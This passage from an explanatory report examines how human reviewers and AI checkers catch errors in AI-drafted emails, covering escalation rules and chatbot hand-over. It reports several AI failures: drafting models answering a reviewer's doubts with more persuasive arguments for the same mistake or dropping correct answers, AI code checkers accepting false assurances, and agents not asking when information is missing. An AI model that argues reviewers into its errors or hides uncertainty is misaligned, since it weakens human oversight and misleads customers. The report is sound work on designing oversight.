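| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
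| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall scores didn't improve significantly either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. It rose by only one, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right.

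That would be a bad trade for the email company. In every 100 drafts, accuracy would rise 19 points on the four faulty ones and fall five points on the other 96. A billing specialist with the contract open would probably overrule correct drafts less often than someone estimating carbohydrates from a photograph, but the company would have to measure this.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that forming an answer works better than waiting half a minute. Participants who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong, while those who found the task more demanding did better. A company that lets reviewers choose the screen they like best could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

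Forming an answer before seeing the AI's seems to keep people from deferring to it mainly when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered questions before seeing an AI system's prediction. When the two disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% if they had been most confident. Answering first would therefore help an experienced billing specialist more than a new one.

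Thinking first can also affect how people check later work. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week, then judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. For the essay, one group had a chatbot built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that would write text from the start. Until people in another group had written down a position and an argument for it, their chatbot only coached them.

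All groups found about half of the flaws. The group that had to think first checked the passages in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 for the group with the ordinary chatbot, but had spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay, so the total time was the same. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort helped people understand the subject, which made checking quicker. This is doubtful, because people who wrote the whole essay without AI should have understood the subject at least as well, and they took 21.0 minutes to check the passages.

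A milder form of forcing is to ask people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest answered no questions.

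People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the paper's simple averages but the least accurate in its statistical model. The model also reverses which tasks were hard, so the results may have been coded backwards. This is weak evidence for adding questions to every review.

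A cheaper option is to ask the reviewer for one decisive fact before showing the draft. The billing specialist could read the customer's message and account record and enter the exit fee. The draft would then appear, and software would compare its fee with the specialist's. At 20 seconds a draft, this check would cover its cost if it raised detection by about three percentage points. It would have caught the faulty waiver, but not the missing phone call.

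### Sources beside the claims

Linking each claim to its source saves the reviewer from searching for evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. The researchers had generated the system's responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity.

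| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the high agreement with wrong answers. The comparison between rows is more useful. Links were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and clearly reduced agreement with wrong ones.

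Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more. People who opened sources also spent about a minute longer on the question, so a gain of 13 percentage points would only just be worth the time in the email example.

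Links can affect people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Several wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. But the presence of sources is a poor reason for confidence, since an evaluation cited by Kim and colleagues found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

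People open evidence much more often when it is nearby. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in boxes on the same screen as an AI system's verdict on a factual claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three people never opened any. Convenience probably explains part of the difference from the experiment with links, but these participants also had a different task. They had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

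Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-trust. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and sent 27% of the right ones for more research. If reviewers at the email company held up correct drafts at that same 27% rate, they would delay about 2,600 a month. The company's rate would probably be lower, because half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious.

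A source also has to cover the whole claim. When a draft applies a rule to a case, the screen should show both the rule's condition and the fact that is supposed to meet it. To catch the mistake in the exit-fee email, the reviewer needs to see "last seven weeks of the contract" next to this customer's end date, because a link to the waiver policy alone would not have exposed it.

### Explanations

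In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model's explanations made people agree with its answer more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. People can also read an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants with no real explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Those explanations didn't significantly increase acceptance of wrong verdicts, perhaps because the documents were still one click away.

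Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research on this idea, which found that people rely less on an AI system when checking its recommendation takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. An explanation is therefore useful if it makes the answer quicker to check, but may do harm if it only makes the answer sound better.

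If the explanation for the faulty waiver were "The customer qualifies because her contract is close to its end," a reviewer would have nothing to test. Any reader could see the error if the explanation were instead "The contract ends in 12 weeks, and the waiver covers only the last seven."

Some of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, an improvement on the 83% for those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the comparison depends on a few questions.

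A business can ask its drafting tool to give reviewers the facts and the rule that applies separately, without an argument. The tool may still get a fact wrong, so reviewers should see details such as dates directly from the account record, not the model's restatement.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting directs reviewers' limited attention to the text most likely to be wrong, but they may read everything else less carefully. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without highlighting. Software then highlights half of all errors, and reviewers catch 90% of those. If they still catch 60% of the errors in unmarked text, overall detection rises to 75%. If they skim the unmarked text and catch only 20% of its errors, overall detection falls to 55%. Reviewers have to catch at least 30% of the unmarked errors to keep overall detection from falling below 60%.

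The breast-screening readers described by Sánchez missed more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark when they had its help than when they read without it.

Evidence on highlighting in text is mixed. Kim and colleagues describe earlier experiments that showed people a model's uncertainty, in some cases by marking the doubtful parts of its responses. They report that some types of uncertainty information helped people and others didn't. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. Highlighting within the text had no notable effect on over-reliance. However, highlights that show what a suggestion is based on may work differently from highlights that mark doubt.

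Highlighting the source may be safer than highlighting the draft. In Bedi and colleagues' study, software that highlighted the medical records instead of the AI summary helped clinicians find more omissions. Highlights in the source direct reviewers to material they might not have read, whereas highlights in a draft can imply that the rest is safe to skip.

The label also matters, because a green tick can lead reviewers to assume that the sentence is right, whereas "Source found" describes exactly what the software did. A company can test whether highlighting makes reviewers miss errors by planting some in unmarked text and comparing how many they catch with the highlighting on and off.

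### Checklists by type of error

A checklist reminds a reviewer to look for errors that nothing in the draft draws attention to. But people can tick boxes without looking, just as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down numbers without noticing them. Skipping a check is harder if the item requires information that the reviewer can only get by checking.

| Kind of error | What the reviewer records |
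|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | The passage that supports the claim |
| Wrong figure | The figure in the customer's record |
| Misapplied rule | The rule's condition, and the fact that meets it |
| Omission | Each point in the customer's message, and where the draft answers it |
| Wrong tone | Anything that calls for special care, such as a death |
| Disclosed private data | The person to whom each personal detail belongs |

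Going through all six items would take far more than a minute, so the list for each type of email should include only the items that match its usual errors. For emails about exit fees, these might be misapplied rules and omissions. Checking for misapplied rules would have exposed the faulty waiver, and checking for omissions would have exposed the unanswered point about the phone call.

A checklist can also make a reviewer too ready to approve. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes a small pilot in which an AI model looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of code functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The model judged 10 pairs correctly by itself and 11 when given notes from a code analysis tool. When the same notes came as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list.

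Results from one model on 30 pairs are weak evidence about human reviewers. But a person could make the same mistake, because finishing a checklist feels like finishing the review, and the draft may contain an error the list doesn't cover. Ending the list with an open question, such as "If someone complained about this email, what would the complaint be?", at least prompts the reviewer to look beyond the listed items.

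### A second reviewer

The first reviewer in the example catches 240 of the 400 faulty drafts and leaves 160. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 60% would leave 64. But if knowing that a colleague has approved the drafts cuts the second reviewer's detection rate to 30%, 112 faulty drafts remain.

The first reviewer might also relax, knowing that someone else will check. If the first caught 45% of the errors and the second caught 30% of the rest, 154 would get through, barely fewer than the 160 that get past a single reviewer who feels fully responsible. These lower rates are assumptions, but experiments by Wolfe's group give some reason to worry. Having people search in pairs was one of the remedies that failed to stop them from missing rare targets.

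The second detection rate can also fall when both reviewers are careful and neither knows the other's decisions. Suppose, as before, that 200 of the 400 errors are wrong digits and 200 are misapplied rules, and that each reviewer catches 82% of the wrong digits and 31% of the misapplied rules.

| Errors remaining | Wrong digits | Misapplied rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 200 | 400 |
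| After the first reviewer | 36 | 138 | 174 |
| After an equally skilled second reviewer | 6 | 95 | 102 |
| After a rules specialist instead | 36 | 28 | 64 |

The first reviewer catches 57% of the errors, while the equally skilled second reviewer catches only 42% of the remaining ones, because most of those are hard to catch. A manager might mistake the lower rate for carelessness. In the last row, the second reviewer is a specialist who looks only for misapplied rules and is assumed to catch 80% of them. Giving the second reviewer different knowledge and a different task leaves far fewer errors than repeating the first check.

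Reviewing all 10,000 drafts a second time, at $3 each, costs $30,000 a month, which is more than it saves. If the second review is independent of the first, it prevents 96 errors worth $19,200. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the remaining errors, it prevents 48 worth $9,600. A second review is worthwhile for emails that tell customers on medical equipment about a power cut, where an error costs $5,000. If 1.6% of these emails are still wrong after the first review, a second reviewer who catches only 30% of those errors prevents an average loss of $24 per email, compared with the $3 cost of the review.

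To keep the second check independent, the company can hide the first reviewer's decision until the second reviewer has decided. Liu and Gao provide evidence, though from AI reviewers, that a false assurance can do more damage than a false alarm. In their main study, AI models checked code accompanied by notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing.

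The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them much more often. The models tended to investigate warnings but accept assurances. If people behave similarly, "already approved" is the worst thing to show a second reviewer. Making each person responsible for a particular check also helps, because neither can then assume the other did it.

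A fresh look can find missed errors, as it did when radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment reread the mammograms in a laboratory. But the radiologists also expected more cancers there, so not all of the improvement came from looking again.

### Checks by software

Ordinary software is the best way to check exact rules. It can add up an invoice, compare a fee with the price list, or confirm that a reference number exists. In the exit-fee case, it could compare the weeks left on the contract with the waiver period. It works as well on the ten-thousandth draft as on the first.

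Automated checks, like software tests, establish less than they may seem to. Looking up a citation can show that a report exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. An arithmetic check can confirm a total even when the figures are from the wrong year. It is therefore most useful to give the reviewer a record of what the software checked, along with the result.

### AI models as checkers

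An AI model can check things that are hard to reduce to a fixed rule, such as whether a paragraph overstates its evidence. How well it does this depends on the model, the task and the instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) placed 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find it.

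The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check figures, tables and claims. Changing the instructions takes almost no effort and nearly doubles detection, but the models still missed 78% of the errors.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. When given only the text and the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the paper's tables show it rising. Adding images of the charts lowered detection and raised the scores the models gave the papers. About half of the reviews written without the charts described them anyway.

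The leading models of 2025 also struggled to find hard errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI to create 713 examples, each a machine learning paper with an inserted error that undermined a central claim. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, placing the error among its top three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed it among its top ten in 21.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%.

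Newer models have done far better on some tasks, such as finding the errors planted in psychology papers for Litvak's test and those in the financial briefs of *Counting the Bandages*. The tasks differ too much for the scores to show a rate of progress, but a business shouldn't rely on results from 2024 or 2025 models to decide whether to use an AI checker now. Instructions still matter with a current model, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed errors in the financial briefs only when told that they were rare. A company should test its own checker on its own drafts.

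The passages a checker flags also take time to examine. A person who followed up all ten passages GPT-5 flagged in each paper in the *FLAWS* test would read about 26 passages for every error found, even though every paper contained an error. In a queue where only 4% of drafts are faulty, a checker that always flagged ten passages would be useless. It has to be able to report that it found nothing, and the company should count its false alarms on correct drafts.

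### Errors that the drafter and the checker share

Suppose an AI checker catches half of the 400 faulty drafts and the reviewer would catch 60%. If the two catch errors independently, 80 errors reach customers. If the checker catches only errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, 160 reach customers, as many as without the checker. If it catches everything that the reviewer would miss, none do. The checker's detection rate is 50% in all three cases, so the company should judge a checker by how many of the reviewer's missed errors it finds.

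A checker is likely to repeat the drafting model's mistakes if the cause affects both. If the company's guidance mentions the waiver but omits the seven-week limit, a drafter and a checker that rely on it will both conclude that the customer can leave free of charge. Using another company's model won't fix that, because the fault is in the guidance. A different model may help if the fault is in how the first one reads a rule. Either way, the checker needs the contract terms and the account record as well as the draft.

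Having the checker examine claims one at a time can also help. Liu and Gao tried telling the code-checking models to be more sceptical of the tool's notes, but the instruction that had worked best failed when they repeated the test on new code. They then had a model check each note in a separate request and showed it which notes had turned out to be false. In tests with false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points without making it worse when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. A business could split a draft into claims in the same way, although this takes more computing and may miss omissions from the draft.

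The same problem arises if an AI system makes the final decision after reading other AI reviews. In Alharbi's experiment, an AI editor read each paper and two AI reviews of it, then decided whether to accept it. Its decisions exactly matched those from averaging the reviewers' scores, so the extra stage added nothing to them.

Even a good checker helps only if reviewers act on what it finds. The peer-review paper by Kim and colleagues describes a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 machine learning conference, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. Only 27% of them made revisions. The feedback did lead to more informative reviews, according to assessors who didn't know which reviewers had received it. Some of the other 73% may have had good reasons to change nothing, but a business can't assume that reviewers will fix whatever its checker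 flags.

### Questioning the model that wrote the draft

A reviewer with doubts may ask the drafting model whether it is sure. Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants questioned the model behind a draft in this way, it responded with more persuasive argument. This is a particular danger for conscientious reviewers, who ask because something looks wrong and may be reassured by a better argument for the same mistake.

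Models can also abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it. Liu and Gao cite research in which models often did so, even when the argument against the answer was bad. A reviewer who asks "Are you sure about the waiver?" therefore learns little from the reply, because the model may defend a wrong answer or apologise for a right one.

Asking the model for evidence is more useful than asking it whether it is sure. The billing specialist could have the model quote the waiver's conditions and the contract's end date, then compare both with the originals. He could also give a different model the customer's message and records, without the draft, and ask it to work out the fee. If it arrives at £150, he can settle the conflict by reading the contract. He still needs to read the contract if the second model agrees that the customer can leave free of charge, because both models may have misapplied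 the same rule.

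## Escalation when a reviewer is unsure or finds a serious error

Even after a careful check, a reviewer may not know which of two policies is current, or may know the right answer but lack the authority to give it. In either case, the draft needs to go to someone with the knowledge or authority to decide.

A reviewer doesn't have to think that a draft is probably wrong before escalating it. Let q be the chance that it is wrong, as the reviewer sees it, and let L be the loss from an escaped error, as in the routing formula. If the person who receives the case always gets it right, escalating is better than releasing the draft when:

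q × L > cost of handling the case + cost of the delay

At the hypothetical email company, suppose an escalated case takes 15 minutes of a team leader's time, worth $15, and the delay costs $5. With L at $200, the threshold is 20/200, or 10%. Reviewers are right to escalate drafts at that threshold even though nine out of ten will turn out to be correct.

### One letter through three levels

Before a case arises, a company has to decide what triggers an escalation, who receives it, what evidence goes with it, how long the recipient has to respond, what happens if nobody answers, and who hears the outcome. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025), a brief from the consultancy's chief executive, recommends keeping the escalation path clear and simple.

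In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop uses an AI system to draft refund letters. A customer reports a cracked frame on a £900 sofa seven weeks after delivery, and the system drafts a refusal based on the shop's 30-day limit for returns. But that limit is for customers who change their minds, and the shop's policy allows refunds for faults within 90 days.

| Level | Who decides | What they can do | Time limit | If nobody answers |
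|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer | Correct the letter, or hold it and escalate | 10 minutes | The letter stays in the queue |
| 2 | Refunds lead | Interpret the policy and approve refunds | 2 working hours | A deputy receives the case, and the letter stays on hold |
| 3 | Head of customer service | Stop the tool and contact other customers | Same day | AI drafting of refund letters stops |

The reviewer remembers a 90-day rule, but the help article that the draft cites mentions only 30 days. He holds the letter and sends the refunds lead the draft, the customer's message, the delivery date and both versions of the rule. He also asks her whether the 30-day limit applies to a fault. She can answer that in minutes, whereas "please check this" would make her repeat the whole review.

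She confirms that the 90-day rule applies, approves the £900 refund and signs off a corrected letter, which goes out that afternoon. But the mistake came from the help article, so other letters may contain it too. She escalates that problem separately, so the customer doesn't have to wait. The head of customer service stops AI drafting for letters about faults. The employee who maintains the tool discovers that a colleague shortened the article three weeks ago and deleted the 90-day rule.

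The outcome has to reach both the maintainer and the reviewer. The maintainer restores the article and adds the sofa letter to the tool's test cases, because otherwise the next draft would repeat the mistake. The reviewer learns that his suspicion was right.

### Why silence should hold the work

Some approval systems release a draft if nobody objects in time, which is a poor default for escalated drafts because reviewers have marked them as doubtful. Suppose the email company's reviewers escalate 200 drafts a month and 30% of them are wrong, compared with 4% of all drafts. If team leaders miss the time limit on 20 of them, releasing those 20 would send out about six faulty emails and lose the company $1,200. Holding them for another day would cost $100, or $5 each. Releasing them would be cheaper only if a day's delay cost more than $60 per draft.

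Releasing a draft when the team leader doesn't respond also rewards team leaders for ignoring their queue, since unanswered cases disappear from it. If the drafts stay on hold, unanswered cases pile up where a manager can see them.

Toyota's assembly lines use a similar default. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they haven't resolved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops.

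Holding an urgent message is dangerous. A customer who relies on medical equipment needs to know about tomorrow's power cut today, even if the reviewer doubts one detail of the email. The company can send the facts staff have confirmed, such as the date and starting time, and phone the customer about the rest. In less urgent cases, a short reply with a date by which the customer will hear back makes the wait easier, provided the company keeps to it.

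### Comparing triggers

A fixed rule sends a draft to someone senior whatever the reviewer thinks of it. Companies might use these rules for legal claims, large refunds, medical or financial advice, and statements about named people. They are most useful for errors that reviewers are likely to miss. For example, most of the physicians in Biro's simulation overlooked the possible blood clot, but a rule that escalated every message describing signs of a clot would not have relied on them to notice it.

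But a rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. If the furniture shop required approval for refunds above £500, the rule would still miss the sofa letter, which refuses a refund. Rules about money tend to protect the company from paying too much, so the shop would also need a rule for refusals to protect customers.

Reviewers who escalate work when they are unsure can catch problems that nobody foresaw, such as the conflict between the two return periods. But a company that relies only on their doubts will miss the errors that reviewers find convincing.

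When work is important enough for two reviewers to check, disagreement between them is a useful trigger for escalation. If each independently catches 31% of misapplied rules, as Beck and colleagues' workers did, they will disagree on about 43% of those errors and both miss about 48%. Passing disagreements to a specialist is worthwhile, but agreement is weak evidence that a rule was applied correctly. Settling disagreements by seniority or a quick chat would be a mistake, because the reviewer who objects may be the only one who has seen the problem.

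A customer's complaint comes after release, so acting on it can only limit the damage. Potts and Sudhof's study of chatbot conversations suggests that many customers never complain, so when one customer complains about a misstated policy, several others may have received the same answer. The company should look for them as well as reply to the complaint.

A rise in errors can show that the whole tool has a fault. The email company's reviewers check 500 drafts a day and normally correct 12 of them. If corrections occur at random, the count will reach 23 on about three days in 1,000, so 23 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the tool's error rate doubled and reviewers still caught 60% of faulty drafts, they would average 24 corrections a day, and the alarm would go off on about 60% of days.

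One weakness of this alarm is that corrections also fall when reviewers stop checking properly. BCG suggests comparing the share of outputs that reviewers reject with the share that were wrong in testing. If 20% were wrong in testing but reviewers reject only 5%, either the tool has improved or the reviewers are missing errors.

The daily total of corrections can also miss a fault in one type of email. Suppose ten of the 500 drafts are exit-fee emails, and five of them suddenly go wrong. Reviewers would correct about three, which would hardly change the daily total but would stand out in a separate count for exit-fee emails.

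Counting errors by type also makes it cheaper to stop the tool. If writing an email by hand takes four minutes longer than checking a draft, stopping all AI drafting adds about 33 hours of staff work a day, which costs $1,500. When the error rate doubles, eight more errors a day reach customers, at a loss of $1,600, so a complete stop saves only about $100 a day. Stopping only the exit-fee drafts adds 40 minutes of work, which costs $30, and prevents about two errors that would lose $400.

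### Why people don't escalate

Escalating takes the reviewer's time, but the benefit goes to the customer and the company. A reviewer who spends six minutes writing up a case could have checked one and a half more drafts in that time. If managers judge reviewers by drafts per hour, a reviewer near a deadline has a good reason to approve a doubtful draft.

According to BCG, many systems have no way to flag a wrong answer, and reviewers often have to complete tedious paperwork to justify an objection because their colleagues assume that the system is right. Some organisations may even require staff to accept the system's output. BCG recommends a "report" button on the review screen and a plan for what happens after someone presses it. BCG is a consultancy drawing on its work with clients, and it doesn't measure how common these problems are.

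Blaming reviewers for false alarms is especially harmful because a good escalation rule produces many of them. With the threshold at 10%, most borderline cases will be false alarms. A manager who treats each one as a mistake teaches reviewers to wait until they are nearly certain.

A reviewer who is willing to speak up can still lack the authority to hold a draft. If he needs a manager's permission, he has to persuade the manager before anyone investigates. It is better to let any reviewer hold any draft and to limit who can release it afterwards.

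Unclear ownership has a similar effect. The refunds team may see the sofa letter as a fault in the AI tool, while the tool's maintainer sees it as a question about refund policy. Each can reasonably pass the case to the other, and a reviewer who sees this happen may not bother to escalate the next case. Naming one person and a deputy to receive each type of case prevents this.

Research on hospitals suggests that a low number of error reports can be a bad sign. In the 1990s, the team researcher Amy Edmondson compared nursing units. Those with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A review team that never escalates anything may likewise be keeping quiet about its doubts.

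The comparison has limits. A nurse who reports a medication error may be admitting a personal mistake, while a reviewer is reporting a fault in a machine's work, which should be easier. However, the reviewer often isn't sure there is a fault and may fear looking ignorant.

Toyota's cord is also only a partial guide for an office. Stopping an assembly line holds up many people, while holding an email usually delays one customer, so an office can tolerate more false alarms. But a misapplied rule takes some explaining, whereas a team leader on an assembly line can often see a badly fitted part. The quick response is the most useful part of Toyota's system for an office to copy, because people soon stop reporting problems if nobody responds.

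### Hand-over from an AI system to a person

When an AI system deals with customers directly, nobody reviews its replies before they are sent. The system has to detect that it needs help, or the customer has to ask for a person.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automated checks, defines a hand-over as a reply that transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket that a specialist will handle, or tells the customer that a person will be in touch. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count. A general help link doesn't either, because the customer has to start again.

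AI systems commonly hand a conversation over to a person when the customer asks for one, the topic is sensitive, the customer shows signs of frustration, or the system repeatedly fails to solve the problem. A system can recognise repeated failure only if it tracks the whole conversation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that counts its clarifying questions and the customer's requests for a person, then applies a fixed policy to those counts instead of reacting to a single keyword. The system resets the counts when the subject changes, so that an earlier problem doesn't trigger a needless transfer.

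The employee who takes over should receive the customer's request, the relevant records, everything the AI system has promised and the reason for the hand-over. They should also receive the full conversation, because a summary written by the AI system can omit an important promise. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested AI agents on 2,500 simulated complaints from five industries, in which the customer's circumstances emerged gradually during each conversation. The agents performed substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start. An employee would probably benefit too, although the test involved only AI agents.

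#### How well AI agents recognise that they need help

AI agents often carry on when they should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each altered so that three to five pieces of information were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask a simulated person questions and had three attempts at each task. These are the results for the database tasks.

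| Model | Tasks solved with all the information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

The third column is a harsh measure because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. The last column is fairer, and even there the best model missed nearly four gaps in ten. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. Between 44% and 74% of the models' questions were irrelevant and wasted the simulated person's time.

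Most of the gaps became clear only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Similarly, a customer's first message may look routine until the AI system opens the account, so a company that decides whether to hand over a case from that message alone will miss such cases.

These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may ask more often. The tasks also weren't from customer service, where a narrower range of problems may make hand-over easier. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers and routes their cases in a regulated business. More than 90% of its hand-overs were appropriate, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed it. The developers tested the agent themselves using synthetic scenarios, and real customers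 may be less clear about what is wrong.

Models also differ in how cautious they are. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model was also given the accuracy of a simple prediction, then either acted on its own answer or passed the case to a person. Under Chow's reject rule, with the email company's figures of $20 and $200, a model would escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 90%.

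The models' actual thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its cases when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. A company that swapped one for the other could have far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition that the researchers tested.

Telling a model what mistakes cost can help, especially if it reasons before choosing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and gave it more reasoning effort. The share of its choices that were right given those costs rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model that they trained to calculate the costs step by step got essentially every choice right when its instructions included the accuracy figure, and about 84% right without it. A customer's email doesn't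 include such a figure, so a company would first have to estimate one from past cases.

How a company scores its AI system can also discourage hand-overs. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) reports that AI graders sometimes marked a correct transfer as a failure. In one example, an agent traced a phone fault to a locked SIM card that it could not unlock, and passed the customer to a person. A company that rewards its system for finishing conversations without human help should expect fewer hand-overs, including fewer necessary ones.

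#### The timing of a hand-over

In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats in the AI group by what led a worker to take over. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled from the start.

| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Change in duration | Change in customers returning within a week | Change in rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 4,879 | +21% | None detected | None detected |
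| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | None detected | −0.86 |

(The durations convert the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages, so they differ from the figures in its text. The fall of 3.2 points is only weakly significant.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that early takeover works better, since the frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the timing. Customers who became frustrated with the AI may have been harder to please whoever helped them, and matching on recorded characteristics can't fully correct for that. In the last row, customers gave much lower ratings even when the AI finished the chat alone and they were no more likely to come back, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been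 with the AI's manner.

Workers' effort fell modestly after a frustration alert, to an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus only on chats the AI wasn't eligible to handle. A company that wants people to rescue difficult conversations should reward them for doing it well.

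The workers in the experiment supervised the AI while handling their own chats, which customers rated slightly higher than before. Dedicated supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and burn out from dealing with angry people all day.

Hand-over also depends on whether anyone is free. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites OpenTable, whose customer service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. Escalating less is reasonable when waits are long, but it lets more errors through at the busiest times. The paper also considers having an agent ask early, keep working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

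California has set a time limit for responding when a customer asks for a person. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, and the law doesn't require an AI system to detect when it needs human help.

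CalChamber (2026), a business group, objected that time limits in an earlier version of the bill would rush staff and cause mistakes. The final law partly answers this objection because it limits waiting, not the time an employee spends on a problem. But it also aims to keep total waiting and hold time under an hour, so an employee who puts a customer on hold to look up a rule may still feel rushed.

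### Air Canada and Cursor

Two companies sent customers wrong answers that nobody had reviewed, and then handled the complaints differently.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes this reply, which linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case isn't evidence about language models.

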